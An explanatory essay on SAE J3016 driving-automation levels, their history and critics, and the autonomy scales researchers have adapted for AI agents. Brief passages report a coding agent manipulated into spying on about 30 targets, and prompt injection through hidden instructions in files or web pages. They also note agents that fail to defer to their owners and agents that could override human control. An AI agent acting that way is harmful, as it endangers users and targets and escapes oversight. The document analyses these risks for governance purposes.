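# Driving-automation levels as a model for the staged deployment of AI agents

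## Driving levels, AI agents and the idea of granting autonomy in steps

Levels of driving automation are numbered categories that describe how a person and a machine split the work of driving. The set in common use runs from 0, where the person does everything, to 5, where the machine can drive anywhere a reasonably skilled person could. SAE International, a professional association of engineers, defines these levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016. Carmakers use the levels to describe what they sell, and lawmakers use them to specify which cars a rule covers. Over roughly the same period, regulators have allowed driverless cars onto public roads in steps. Researchers have since drawn up similar scales for AI agents, and the companies that build the most capable AI models now release them in stages.

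Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016. The *driving task* is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed and responding to the road. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions the makers designed the automation for, which can include road type, speed, weather, time of day and place. *Fallback* is what the person or the system does when the automation fails or is about to leave that domain. A *minimal risk condition* is the stable, stopped state that the person or the system brings the car to when a trip cannot or should not continue, such as parked on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights flashing.

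SAE's definition of the driving task follows J. A. Michon, a researcher on driver behaviour who in 1985 divided driving into strategic effort (deciding whether, when and where to go), tactical effort (overtaking, changing lanes, picking a speed) and operational effort (making the split-second corrections that keep a car in its lane). SAE includes only tactical and operational effort in the driving task, so even at the highest level of automation, someone other than the system normally decides where the car goes.

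An *AI agent* is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out several steps toward a goal set by a user, with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A *frontier lab* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains some of the most capable AI models.

### The six levels

At Level 0 the driver performs the whole driving task, even in a car with automatic emergency braking, because the braking system intervenes only momentarily. A Level 1 feature provides sustained control of either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature controls both, while the driver supervises. At Level 3 the system performs the entire driving task inside its operational design domain. The person may stop supervising but has to take over when the system issues a request. A Level 4 system is still limited to its domain, but it also performs the fallback, bringing the car to a minimal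 risk condition if nobody takes over. A Level 5 system has no domain limits and can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could.

For someone in the driver's seat, the big change comes between Levels 2 and 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on the website of the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, explains that "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". The same page treats a level, together with an operational design domain, as the developer's promise to the public. That is a fair description, since manufacturers assign the levels themselves, according to what they designed a feature to do.

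### From seabed robots to road cars

Numbered levels of automation predate self-driving cars. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels for underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance. Divers were working at depths that put their lives at serious risk, and nobody could yet build a robot that would do one-off seabed jobs unaided. The practical option was to add modest computer help to remotely operated machines and leave the planning to a person. In one experimental system at their MIT laboratory, an operator could teach a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut and put it in a box, start the routine with a button, and take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

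At the lowest of the ten levels, a human does the whole job. In the middle, the computer picks an action and carries it out only if the human approves. At the highest, the computer acts without asking and does not have to report what it did. The MIT engineers also distinguished *sharing* control, where the person and computer work on the same task at once, from *trading* it, where one hands the task to the other. In those terms, a driver shares control with a Level 2 feature and trades it with a Level 3 system.

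Sheridan seems to have thought of the list as a rough aid, and by 2000 he was remarking that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he expected. That year, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each of these to a different degree. A collision-warning system, for example, automates nearly all of the gathering and analysis but leaves the choice and the braking to the driver. A single number from one to ten describes such a system badly. Parasuraman and his co-authors also stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can burden the operator with new coordination work.

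In a 2020 text hosted by STS Roundtable, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected that the four-stage version still treats full automation as the goal. He argued that a one-dimensional scale can represent only cases where more automation means less human control, and he named SAE's levels as an example of how influential such scales remain. His objection has some force, because anti-lock brakes are highly automated yet give the driver more control over the car. SAE in effect answers it by leaving such devices off the scale. J3016 covers only systems that take over part of the driving on a sustained basis, and those do change what is left for the driver to do.

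The road scales began when Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) asked a project group whether German traffic and liability law could accommodate cars that partly drove themselves. *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, by Gasser, Arzt and colleagues, sorted systems by the tasks that remained for the driver. Its table, dated September 2010, has five degrees: driver only, assisted, partial, high and full automation. Under partial automation, the driver must monitor the system permanently. Under high automation, the driver need not monitor it but must respond to a prompt within a certain time, because the system cannot reach a minimal risk condition from every situation. A fully automated system can reach that condition from every situation, but only within a stated application. The group's example, a "motorway pilot" that would brake to a standstill if the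 driver ignored its request, is Level 4 on SAE's later scale.

The United States developed its levels to meet a different need. Automated cars were being tested in several states, and those states and the companies involved wanted advice on how to test safely on public highways. In 2013 NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, issued its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*, which defined five levels, numbered 0 to 4, that differed significantly from the German degrees. Level 1 included electronic stability control and automatic braking, which SAE leaves at Level 0. Level 4 covered any vehicle that could handle an entire trip without a driver available, whether or not it could do so everywhere. Level 4 was still hypothetical, and NHTSA knew of no prototype that could use public roads without someone in the driver's seat ready to take control.

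SAE's version appeared a few months later. Smith (2014), a member of the committee that wrote it, announced the 12-page information report in *SAE defines six levels of driving automation*. The committee had largely adopted the German degrees and added a sixth category at the top, unlimited by place or weather. The three schemes competed for a time, and *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report*, from an industry research project, lists all of them as under consideration. The federal government then gave up its own levels, and the US Department of Transportation used SAE's six in NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016). The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking judged that this made SAE's J3016 the de facto global standard.

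SAE revised J3016 in September 2016, June 2018 and April 2021, when it reached 41 pages. SAE wrote the 2021 edition jointly with ISO, the international standards body, and added terms for people who support a driverless car remotely. *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (SAE International, 2021), an interview about that edition, describes J3016 as "sort of the 'Constitution'" of the field, with other standards filling in the detail. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) treats the successive editions as a record of what engineers learned. The definitions changed as the technology did, so a scale proposed now for AI agents, a younger technology, may also need revising.

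Standards catalogues still list SAE International's April 2021 text as the current edition. ISO has marked the technically equivalent ISO/SAE document, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), for revision. ISO and SAE began work on a successor in August 2023, but neither has published one.

### Three things that "autonomy" blurs

J3016 does not use the word "autonomous" for cars. SAE explains that robotics researchers long used the word for systems with both the "ability and authority" to make decisions independently, but its meaning later broadened to little more than "automated". Ability and authority are separate, and the levels depend mainly on a third factor, how much is left to the human.

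*Capability* is what a system can technically do. *Permission* is what it may do without asking a human first. The *human's role* is what a person is expected to do while the system runs, which may be to supervise, to stand by, or to do nothing.

The German project group immediately found a gap between what cars could do and what the law allowed. It assumed that manufacturers could already build partial automation into production cars for simple situations such as motorway driving. But the international rule on steering systems required automatic steering to switch off above 12 km/h, so Gasser and colleagues concluded that their "motorway assistant" was not lawful at motorway speeds. The same gap can exist at Level 5, the top of the scale. SAE International still classes a car as Level 5 if it can drive on every road in the United States but is barred by law from Canada, because the limit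 is legal and not technical.

The human's role can likewise vary independently of the system's capability. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, since nobody aboard has to do anything. A Level 3 system that handles mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to engineer, but it needs a person on standby. A person's role can also differ from what they actually do. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control holds the distance to the car ahead is still the driver in SAE's terms.

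The manufacturer of a car sold to the public decides what an automated driving feature can do, in which conditions it will switch on and what the owner must do while it is on. These three things are fairly closely linked by the time the car is sold. With AI agents, they are much easier to change separately. An agent that looks after a company's servers may be able to delete a database, but it may or may not have the password it would need, and an engineer may or may not check each command first. The company can change the password or the checking in an afternoon, without changing the model.

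Some assessors therefore score these things separately. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, rate an agent on twelve dimensions. One is human supervision, which ranges from approval of every action to no real-time oversight. Another is the actions the agent can take, from reading only to executing full transactions, and a third is the systems it can reach, from one internal system to those of outside companies. A high score on any single dimension puts the agent in the highest risk tier, so close supervision cannot offset a dangerous permission. Liu and colleagues also advise users to reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or setting change, which would mean frequent reassessment for many agents.

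### Why the question has come back with agents

AI agents carry out actions themselves, whereas software that only suggests text leaves a human to act on the suggestion. The change is clearest in coding tools, which began as a kind of autocomplete and now include agents that navigate a codebase, edit files and run tests.

AI agents can also act at length with very little supervision. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding agent, Claude Code, into spying on roughly 30 targets around the world. According to Liu and colleagues, the agent carried out around 80 to 90 per cent of the attack by itself. This is good evidence that agents can do such work and have done it against live systems, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the people who chose to leave the agent alone were attackers. Any scheme of graded permission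 therefore also has to deal with the possibility that the person who decides how much freedom an agent gets is the person others need protection from.

Outsiders can also turn an agent against a user who means no harm. In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk reported more than 30 vulnerabilities across more than ten AI coding tools. Some of these flaws would let an attacker run code on the user's machine. In general, the problem arises when an agent reads a file or web page containing hidden instructions and follows them. An attacker can then exploit a permission that looked modest when the user granted it.

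Existing rules give limited help with AI agents. Liu and colleagues point out that American guidance to banks on managing model risk expressly excludes agents, and that the EU's AI Act dates from before agents were common. Regulators are in a similar position to American states in 2013, when automated cars were already in trials and officials were looking for ways to categorise them. Defining levels of autonomy is an obvious response, but Mitchell and colleagues, whom Liu and colleagues cite, argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

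SAE says that the levels in J3016 impose no requirements, imply no judgement about how well a system performs and do not prescribe an order of deployment. If the levels have made driving safer, they must have done so through what people attached to them, such as limits on where a car may drive, a duty on someone to take over, tests before the next permit, and a party who pays after a crash. For levels to make AI agents safer, each of these needs a counterpart for software that can work in many places at once and has no safe place to stop halfway through a bank transfer.

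## How SAE J3016 assigns a level to a driving feature

To assign a level under J3016, a manufacturer works through five questions about what a driving feature is designed to do:

1. Does the feature steer or control speed on a sustained basis? A feature that does neither is Level 0.
2. Does it steer and control speed at the same time? A feature that does only one of them is Level 1.
3. Does it also watch the road and respond to whatever happens there? If the driver still has to do part of this, the feature is Level 2.
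4. Does it also perform the fallback, every time? If it relies on a person, even occasionally, it is Level 3.
5. Did its makers restrict it to certain conditions? If so, it is Level 4. If not, it is Level 5.

In simplified form, the table in which SAE International sets out the answers looks like this:

| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding to the road | Fallback | Operating conditions |
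|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person on standby, who becomes the driver | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
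| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

To count as "sustained", a feature has to keep working both during events on the road, such as a car braking ahead, and between them. This excludes momentary aids such as automatic emergency braking. It also excludes conventional cruise control, which can hold a set speed for hours but does not respond to the car in front, so SAE leaves it at Level 0. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car ahead, is Level 1.

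Much of the confusion about Level 2 concerns watching and responding to the road, which SAE calls object and event detection and response. Level 1 and 2 features do some of this. Adaptive cruise control, for example, has to detect the car ahead to keep its distance. But these features cannot recognise some events, and the driver has to cover those. General Motors' Super Cruise is Level 2 even though it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, explained in a 2021 interview with SAE International that a driver using Super Cruise must be ready to take over without notice, for example if something falls off the truck in front. Her committee also tried to show detection and response on its public chart of the levels, but gave up.

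At Level 4 the system has to guarantee the fallback. A feature that can pull onto the hard shoulder where there is one, but needs the driver on a bridge that has none, is Level 3. According to *Driving Automation Definitions*, a person prompted to drive may have to do so to stay safe at Level 3, but only to reach the destination at Level 4. A Level 4 motorway feature may still alert the person in the driver's seat before the exit. If that person is asleep, the car stops safely but doesn't complete the trip.

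The same reasoning applies when the person is outside the vehicle. Suppose a driverless car can get past a double-parked vehicle only by crossing into the oncoming lane. Wendling classes the car as Level 3 if someone in a control room steers it round with a joystick, and Level 4 if that person only sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre. This distinction is slightly too simple, because remote driving is compatible with Level 4 as long as nobody has to do it to make the vehicle safe. J3016 gives the example of a Level 4 delivery vehicle that breaks down, parks itself at the roadside and waits for a remote driver to take it back to its yard.

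Even a Level 5 car may pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm or on a flooded road, as a sensible person would.

### One car at five levels

SAE International assigns levels to features because a single car can have several features, and the person's job depends on which one is in use. SAE's example is a car with adaptive cruise control, motorway assistance, a traffic-jam feature and automated valet parking.

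On a shopping trip, the owner of a car with features at several levels sets off at Level 0, doing all the driving. The owner then switches on adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature that controls the speed while the owner steers. The motorway assistance is Level 2 because it also steers, while the owner watches the road and steps in when needed. In heavy traffic, the owner engages the traffic-jam feature, which is Level 3 and performs the whole driving task. The owner can now stop watching the road but has to stay able to respond. When the traffic clears, the feature reaches the edge of its operational design domain and issues a request for the owner to resume driving, which the owner does. At the shopping centre, the owner gets out and uses a Level 4 feature to send the car to find a parking space.

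Much of the hardware and software may be the same throughout this trip, so inspecting the car's cameras and computers would not reveal the level. The car doesn't have a single level either. SAE recommends one wording for a car that has a Level 3 feature and another for a car that a Level 3 feature is currently driving. The two descriptions coincide only for vehicles designed to run without a driver on every trip, such as campus shuttles.

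In slides from 2017, SAE International applied the level to all the functions a driver can engage at the same time, whichever system provides them. A speed aid and a steering aid that are each Level 1 would therefore together count as Level 2 when both are on.

Features that do the same job can have different levels. Automated parking can be Level 1 if the car steers into the space while the driver works the pedals. It is Level 2 if the car does both while the driver stands outside holding down a button on the key fob, ready to release it if something gets in the way. Automated valet parking, in which the car parks itself after the owner has walked away, is Level 4.

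### Levels follow the manufacturer's intent

A feature's level is based on what its maker intended, so nobody can measure it. SAE International acknowledges that no complete set of tests could identify or verify the level.

A car that stops in its lane and turns on its hazard lights could be using either a Level 3 or a Level 4 feature. If a Level 3 feature was driving and the person ignored its request to take over, SAE counts the stop as a "failure mitigation strategy", a backup that lies outside the classification. If a Level 4 feature was driving, the same stop may be the minimal risk condition that the system was supposed to reach. The two cases differ in what the maker expected of the person inside.

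Bad performance therefore does not change a feature's level. A Level 5 feature stays at Level 5 even if it meets one road it cannot handle. Someone who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving is still, in SAE's terms, the person responsible for the fallback. A prototype that its developers intend to be Level 4 is Level 4 even when a trained driver supervises it during road tests. Although that driver does what a Level 2 driver does, SAE reasons that the level describes the product the developers are building and that the supervision is a precaution for the test.

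One criticism is that a label nobody can check is worth little. Wendling's answer was that a company claiming Level 3 for a Level 2 feature would expose itself to serious liability, and that its competitors would probably call it out. This is a reasonable answer about companies that overstate a feature's level, but it doesn't address those that understate it. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who works on automated-vehicle safety, argues in *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes* (2022) that companies have tested immature technology without regulatory oversight by pointing to the safety driver and calling the car Level 2. He has accused Tesla of doing so. SAE's rule about prototypes forbids this, but the rule depends on the company's intent, and the main evidence of that intent comes from the company itself.

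The owner's manual is one useful piece of evidence for outsiders. SAE derives the person's role from the design and the maker's instructions to users. If the maker of a feature on sale uses the manual to tell owners to keep watching the road, it cannot consistently call the feature Level 3 or above.

### Why the numbers are not a ranking

SAE describes its levels as nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that they are labels, like bus route numbers, and not a ranking. On this reading, Level 4 is not "better" or more sophisticated than Level 2. A level is not a safety rating either. If a company's driverless car sometimes depends on a remote person to perform the fallback, its driving feature is Level 3 and not Level 4, but SAE holds that one cannot conclude from this that it is unsafe.

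SAE also rules out fractional levels such as 2.5 or 4.7. Suppliers nevertheless use "Level 2+" for features that do more than basic Level 2 ones, to which Wendling responded, "There are no in-betweens!" She argued that a feature either frees the person from watching the road or does not. If the person has to keep paying attention in case the feature makes a mistake, they are still the driver, even if it does all the driving on a good day. SAE also classifies a feature that can reach a minimal risk condition in most situations as Level 3, and does not allow its maker to call it a "partial" Level 4. A buyer may learn something true about what the car can do from the label "Level 2+", but their duties are the same as at Level 2.

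Critics reply that a sequence from 0 to 5 looks like a ladder regardless of the standard's caveats. SAE has partly acknowledged this, and the 2021 edition heads its definitions "Level or Category". Wendling defended J3016 as a convention that could have been different but is at least comprehensive and coherent, and added that it is an engineering standard not really aimed at the general public.

This defence is only half convincing. The guiding principles at the front of J3016 include usefulness to "engineering, law, media, and public discourse", which includes most of the people likely to misread it. Near the end of J3016, SAE also lists "a step-wise progression through the levels" among its adjustments to the German scheme. The table above does show a progression, since each row from Level 1 upwards either gives the system another job or removes a restriction. It seems fairer to say that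 the levels are ordered by how much of the driving the system does, and this order is a poor guide to quality, difficulty or safety.

Even people who explain the levels professionally can mistake them for a ladder. PAVE's *A User’s Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, from a campaign that educates the public about automated vehicles, describes higher numbers as "more capable driving automation technology". This is close to an interpretation that SAE rejects.

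### Role and conditions on one scale

An airport shuttle can run at Level 4 because its surroundings are simple. It follows a fixed course, with barriers that keep out people and other vehicles and an enclosure that protects it from the weather. The system has very little to detect, so full detection and response is fairly easy. Fallback is easy too, because the shuttle can usually stop where it is without another vehicle hitting it.

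A Level 3 feature for open roads has no such help. It has to recognise and respond to cyclists, debris, roadworks and drivers who cut in, possibly in the rain, without anyone watching. The person on standby handles only part of the fallback. The feature needs far more ability than the shuttle even though it has less responsibility.

The division of work between person and system is independent of the conditions in which they do it. SAE International acknowledges this and says that J3016 "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels" for simplicity, so the merging that critics object to was deliberate. To make up for it, SAE states the operational design domain (the conditions a feature is designed to operate in) alongside the level, and calls the pair a *usage specification*, for instance "Level 4, at low speeds, in designated urban centres". Deciding which conditions belong in a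 domain and how to describe them is a large job, and J3016 leaves most of it to others.

The remedy is adequate for engineers, but it leaves a flaw at the top of the scale. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3, or from 3 to 4, changes what the person has to do, but moving from Level 4 to Level 5 changes only where and when the car can go. The public chart in NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* describes each level by the person's role, so it uses the same words for Levels 4 and 5: the system drives, "you ride". The two levels are the same for a passenger inside the service area, but they differ for someone who cannot drive and needs to travel outside it.

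A narrow domain is also weak evidence of a technical limit. SAE notes that a company may restrict its cars to one district because the revenue is there or to manage risk.

### The US military's experience with levels

The Pentagon had already seen problems arise when people treated levels of autonomy as a plan. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, set up a task force to study drones and other unmanned systems. The task force reviewed many of the Pentagon-funded studies on "levels of autonomy" and advised the department to abandon the idea. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), appeared about eighteen months before the first edition of J3016, so it did not assess SAE's levels.

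The Defense Science Board task force thought the armed forces were making too little use of proven autonomous functions, such as automatic landing and an automatic return to base when communications fail. But it objected to how levels affected design. Most of the schemes it saw relied on popularised versions of Sheridan's early list, which the task force believed he had meant as a vocabulary for describing who is doing what at a given moment. Planners had turned the list into a development roadmap with each level as a milestone. Engineers then worked on the computer functions that the next level called for and neglected how person and machine would get the job done together. According to the task force, the resulting systems were brittle, had gaps that extra staff had to fill, and adapted badly to new missions.

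The task force also thought that levels don't accurately describe how such systems work. During a mission, the computer may handle some functions while a person handles others, so a drone can be at several levels at once. The division of work also changes between take-off, the main part of the mission and landing.

Instead of using levels, the task force proposed that designers explicitly allocate each function to a person or a computer. Designers would then examine who uses the system, from the operator of a single vehicle up to the mission commander, and how the allocation changes during the mission. They would also examine the design's trade-offs. For example, software optimised for expected situations may handle unexpected ones poorly.

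Part of this criticism does not apply to J3016. The level belongs to whichever feature is engaged, so a car can change level during a trip, and SAE defines each level by the person's role as well as the machine's. Driving is also a narrower activity than a military mission, so one division of work can hold for a whole stretch of motorway. The objection to roadmaps still applies. A company that sets out to "reach Level 4" is using the number as a milestone, even though SAE states that the levels imply no order of deployment. The company could technically meet this target by restricting the feature to a closed track.

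### Other ways to classify automated driving

The main alternatives for road cars drop the numbers and begin with what the person has to do. Koopman published his after a US industry association, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, had apparently withdrawn its support for the levels. He proposes four modes:

- In *driver assistance*, a licensed driver keeps steering while the car helps, for instance by controlling speed.
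- In *supervised automation*, the car keeps its lane and controls its speed, and the driver watches the road and handles everything else. The car must monitor the driver effectively.
- In *autonomous operation*, no human supervises, and the vehicle is responsible for noticing when it needs help and for staying safe until help arrives.
- In *vehicle testing*, a trained safety driver supervises technology that its developers expect to behave dangerously at times.

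The testing mode is meant to close the Level 2 loophole. A car that an ordinary licensed driver cannot safely supervise is either a test vehicle, which needs a trained driver and a safety management system, or a defective product. Koopman puts most cars that make their own turns at junctions in this category, though he acknowledges that others may disagree.

His scheme has no counterpart to Level 3. Under it, a person may choose to take over from an autonomous car, but safety can never depend on their doing so. One reason he leaves Level 3 out is that some companies use the term for cars that rely on the driver to catch problems, while others use it for cars designed to stop safely by themselves. He reads J3016 as making the Level 3 driver responsible for monitoring the vehicle and for stepping in even without notice. He is right that the driver may get no notice, because SAE expects them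 to react to an obvious failure, such as a burst tyre, even if the system issues no request. But SAE does not require them to monitor anything. It compares the driver's role to responding to a fire alarm, which people do without having watched it. A taxonomy cannot establish whether drivers' attention is reliable enough to respond this way.

Koopman also objects that the levels omit safety work drivers do beyond driving, such as making sure that children have their seat belts on. J3016 covers only the driving task, so SAE would presumably agree that the levels leave this work out but deny that this is a fault. SAE wants neutral definitions, whereas Koopman's scheme includes requirements. Under his scheme, a supervised feature with a worse safety record than ordinary driving counts as defective by design. PAVE's version presents the modes as a complement to the levels for public discussion,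 while engineers continue to use SAE's terms.

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance technology to carmakers, proposed a scheme for consumers in 2023. It classifies features by whether the driver must keep eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, using four categories: eyes on and hands on, eyes on and hands off, eyes off and hands off, and no driver. The scheme separates hands-free systems like Super Cruise from those that require a hand on the wheel, a difference that matters to drivers, whereas SAE classes both as Level 2. It also merges Levels 4 and 5 for vehicles without a driver. The categories are easy to remember, but "eyes off" doesn't specify how quickly the driver must look back at the road, and the maker still chooses the category.

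In a joint report of January 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, recommended taking that choice away from the manufacturer. They proposed a single legal line between features that assist a driver and features that can drive safely without anyone monitoring them. A manufacturer would describe its feature in an application for authorisation, and a regulator would decide whether the feature met the standard. The regulator would also decide whether it needed a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who is able to drive and must respond to a request to take over. If no user-in-charge was needed, a licensed operator would oversee the vehicle. The user-in-charge would not be legally responsible for how the car drove itself but would keep duties such as insurance and children's seat belts, which addresses Koopman's complaint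 about the rest of a driver's work. Parliament adopted the main elements in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, so the legal status of the person in the driver's seat depends on the regulator's decision.

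## How autonomy scales were redrawn for AI agents

Researchers who design autonomy scales for AI agents usually borrow from SAE's levels. Most of these scales have five or six levels, but they differ in what the levels measure.

A hypothetical example makes the scales easier to compare. A company receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month and uses an AI agent to pay them. The agent reads each invoice when it arrives by email and compares it with the purchase order and the delivery record. If all three match and the supplier's bank details haven't changed, it instructs the bank to pay. Otherwise, it holds the payment and asks an accounts clerk to approve or reject it. The clerk can read a log of the agent's actions and switch the agent off, but nobody reviews most payments before they go out.

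### Scales based on the person's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They name their five levels after what the user does:

1. *Operator*: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. *Collaborator*: the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
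3. *Consultant*: the agent leads, and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
4. *Approver*: the agent involves the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or needs sign-off for a consequential action.
5. *Observer*: the user can read the log and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise intervene.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy. To show this, they ask the same agent, with the same model and tools, for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy, and they repeat the request at every level. At Level 1, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At Level 3, it does the reading and asks the user which strands to pursue. At Level 5, it delivers a finished report. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from *agency*, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that has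 only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy.

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent will operate, and that developers would renew the certificate whenever the model, tools or setting changed. In the test they sketch, evaluators run the agent without help, then add more and more human involvement until it reaches a set score. The amount of help it needed determines its level. The test is flawed because it measures ability as well as design, which they had set out to keep separate. A poor agent designed to work alone would fail the first round and receive a lower level.

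The OECD also grades the person's role. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) lists the four degrees of its scale. At the lowest, the system only makes recommendations. At the second, it acts if a human approves ("human-in-the-loop"). At the third, it acts unless a human stops it ("on-the-loop"), and at the highest, it acts with no human involved ("out-of-the-loop"). The invoice agent fits two degrees at once, because the clerk is in the loop for held payments and at most on the loop for the rest.

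*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), an Interface policy brief by Soder, Smakman and colleagues, sorts agents into five levels, based mainly on the user's control, and uses the levels to propose who should pay for harm. An agent's level depends on who decides when and how it acts, how broad its functions are, and how much of the outside world it can reach. The brief assumes that independence, breadth and reach increase together, from narrow, closely supervised agents at Levels 1 and 2 to open-ended agents with little supervision at Level 5. An invoice agent that works with little supervision doesn't fit this pattern, because its job is narrow.

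### Scales adapted from SAE's levels

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts SAE's levels directly. At A.0 the system can do only what its *principal*, the person it works for, dictates. At A.1 it can automate a single task, and at A.2 it can automate a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take control. At A.3 it does most tasks but needs human input on critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight.

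SAE divides one task, driving, into parts and assigns each to the person or the system, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in their adaptation, count how many tasks the system can do. Their A.4 also leaves the principal responsible when the right circumstances no longer hold or the system misbehaves. A car that relied on a person in this way would be Level 3 on SAE's scale, not Level 4.

They recognise that autonomy alone describes an agent poorly, and add three more dimensions: efficacy (how much the agent can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), goal complexity, and generality. They rate both AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3 for autonomy. But they rate AlphaGo at E.1 for efficacy, because it can affect only a board game, and Claude at E.3. Someone deciding how closely to oversee the two systems would learn more from the efficacy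 ratings.

The efficacy scale also has a gap. It sorts environments into simulated, "mediated" (a human has to turn the agent's output into a real effect) and physical. A bank transfer made by an agent fits none of these, because the money is real, no human carries out the instruction, and no object moves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe Claude as mainly mediated, with some ability to act more directly through other software. Much of the work agents now do falls between mediated and physical.

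The scale in Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) also has six levels, from 0 to 5, but the important step is from Level 2 to Level 3. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a Level 2 agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks alone, and a Level 3 agent can also recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand over to a human. *Agents of Chaos* places the agents it studied at Level 2. They sent email, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but could not reliably tell when to defer to their owner.

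### Capability and permission

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed a scale of AI autonomy. According to Lassiter and Bent, the AI's role on this scale rises from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and finally "agent", and the higher roles become possible as AI systems become more capable. Each role has its own risks, such as over-reliance when AI is a tool and mass job displacement when it is an expert. The role names can mislead readers who compare scales, because "consultant" refers to the AI at Morris's Level 2 but to the user at Feng's Level 3.

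Feng and colleagues object to tying the two together, since developers can require a very capable agent to ask before every step. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, go further and give each its own scale. They work for ExxonMobil and wrote the scheme for the company's internal reviews. Their capability levels run from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that can run a whole operation. Their permission levels run from A1 to A5:

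- At A1 a person calls the agent for one bounded task at a time ("hands on").
- At A2 the agent advises, and people do everything that follows ("instructions on").
- At A3 it acts under supervision. A person must approve its actions, or the actions must be reversible, or the company must have some way to limit the damage ("eyes on").
- At A4 people set the goal and the limits in advance but do not approve individual steps, even irreversible ones ("mind on").
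- At A5 people set only policies ("mind off").

Reviewers first assess the system's capability, which limits how much permission it can have. A C3 system, for example, can have at most A3 permission. They then lower the permission until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

Zheng and colleagues describe two deployed systems, each run one level below its capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It is capable of C4 but runs at A3, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but only advises, because a sizing mistake cannot be undone once the equipment is down a well. These cases show that a large company can use the distinction in practice. They are weaker evidence that it prevents accidents,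 since Zheng and colleagues report no error rates at different permission levels.

### Scales based on the program

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels by how much of a program's flow the model controls. At the first level, the program only prints the model's output. At the second, the model picks between two paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it chooses a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth it also decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the fifth, it writes new code and runs it.

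Mitchell and colleagues argue against the top level because language models make plausible-looking mistakes, and when a model takes many steps, one mistake can lead to others. If people have written all the functions a model can use, those functions limit what a mistake can do. A model that can write and run any code has no such limit and could override human control. The researchers conclude that agents with some human control offer a better balance of benefit and risk. They reached this conclusion by sorting published claims about agents under values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, so it rests on reasoning about risks, not on measured rates of harm.

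The main weakness is the definition of a fully autonomous agent. Their text defines it as one that writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels drops this qualification, so a coding assistant that writes a short script and runs it in a sealed test environment would count. Under the table's definition, their position would rule out a very common kind of software. The position is easier to defend with the qualification, and others partly share it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are contained and its capabilities are limited and reliably aligned. Feng and colleagues think their own Level 5 may be justified in a closed environment, or where human intervention would make the result worse.

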